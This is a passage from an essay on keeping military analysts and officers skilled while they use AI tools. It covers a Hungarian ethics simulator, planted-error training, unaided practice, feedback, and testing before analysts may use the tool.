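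A classroom exercise in Hungary suggests that scoring the answers would be difficult. Officer cadets at Ludovika University spent a semester with "Major Plato", a simulation in which a language model presents ethical dilemmas and responds to the cadets' decisions. According to *Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education*, many cadets learned to use phrases the system seemed to reward, such as "proportionality" and "necessity", even where these did not fit the situation. Their weak reasoning showed only when an instructor questioned them afterwards. Some cadets reasoned better over time, but there was no comparison group.

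### Delegating only when necessary

Wood and Rebera advise delegating to opaque systems only when necessary and reviewing afterwards whether it was. They also propose this as a way to address deskilling. A commander who follows the advice uses the tool irregularly and still makes most decisions herself.

Wood and Rebera admit that this leaves a gap. It makes sense to delegate first the task that frees the most capacity, and that will often be the same task. A commander who always hands over the analysis of drone footage may forget how to do it, while remaining good at everything else. Wood and Rebera know of no sure remedy, but they hope that commanders who reflect on their own abilities will notice the decline. This is optimistic, because people judge their own skill poorly.

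A rule could fill part of the gap by making the commander analyse one in ten of the pieces of footage she would otherwise delegate, chosen at random. If she would otherwise delegate seven pieces a day, the rule would give her 140 of the 1,400 chances to practise that she would miss over 200 working days. An outside check of those 140 would also show whether her accuracy was falling, which she cannot learn by reviewing whether she needed to delegate. She could suspend the rule during an attack and make up the practice later.

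### A training programme

An army could combine five methods to train analysts who check a tool's identifications of vehicles. The evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Method | What the analyst does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Checks outputs that include known mistakes | Laboratory experiments, some of them small |
| Deciding first | Records an answer before seeing the tool's | Experiments on over-reliance, but not on keeping skills |
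| Periods without the tool | Works unaided on some days | Indirect evidence from aviation |
| Feedback | Learns which decisions were right | Strong for skill in general, weak for overriding tools |
| Tested authority | Must pass a test to keep using the tool | Common practice in aviation, but no direct test for these tools |

Planting errors in an automated tool's advice during training lets people see enough mistakes to learn from them. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 engineering students on a simulated control system and let some of them see its automated adviser fail. Those students later checked its advice more thoroughly, but the training did not completely stop them from relying on it too much.

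Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools such as hammers. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people stay alert afterwards. Airport security similarly uses software to insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. An army should plant errors only in exercises or in files it has safely separated from real operations, since a forgotten fake target could lead to a strike.

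Deciding before seeing the tool's advice reduces over-reliance but can make people reject good advice. It also gives the analyst practice on every case, which should help her keep the skill, though no study seems to have tested this.

The most obvious remedy is to work without the tool at times. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to learn staff planning both with and without AI, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. But the Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations without the software, so if their skill declined, regular unaided work did not prevent it. Unaided work may also need feedback, so that people learn what they missed.

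That feedback should cover the outputs an analyst accepts as well as those she overrides. If her superiors review only her overrides, she will not learn about the wrong identifications she accepted. Identifying vehicles suits this method because a later image can often show whether an identification was correct.

To tie authority to tested performance, the army needs to measure both the share of wrong outputs an analyst rejects and the share of correct outputs she accepts, because an analyst who rejects everything will catch every error. The test also has to be long enough to tell weak analysts from strong ones. If the pass mark is eight out of ten planted errors, an analyst who normally catches only 60% will still pass about one time in six. With 50 planted errors and a pass mark of 40, she would almost never pass, while one who normally catches 90% would pass 99% of the time. If one output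 in ten is wrong, the 50-error test needs 500 cases, which an analyst could work through over several months.

The European endoscopy society's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* includes requirements for maintaining competence, though it is based on expert consensus, not a trial. A military test should include a part that analysts complete without the tool, and they should retake the test when an update changes how the tool behaves.

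None of these exercises does much to develop the moral skill that concerns Vallor. She doubts that simulators have the gravity of real decisions, and the Hungarian cadets learned to give the answers their simulator accepted. The article about them recommends that an instructor lead the discussion afterwards and grade cadets on their reasons rather than on whether their choices matched the system's. Vallor would restrict automation to tasks at which people consistently make intolerable mistakes. Elsewhere, she would use software to point out morally important facts or give soldiers feedback on their decisions. A program could, for instance, show an officer that she approves strikes more readily at the end of a long shift.

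An army could test the whole programme by introducing it in some units before others, in random order, and testing everyone six months later with and without the tool. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but nobody could tell whether their training was the reason. Random assignment would show whether the new programme makes a difference. If the army repeated the unaided test every year, it would also find out whether its analysts were losing the skill.
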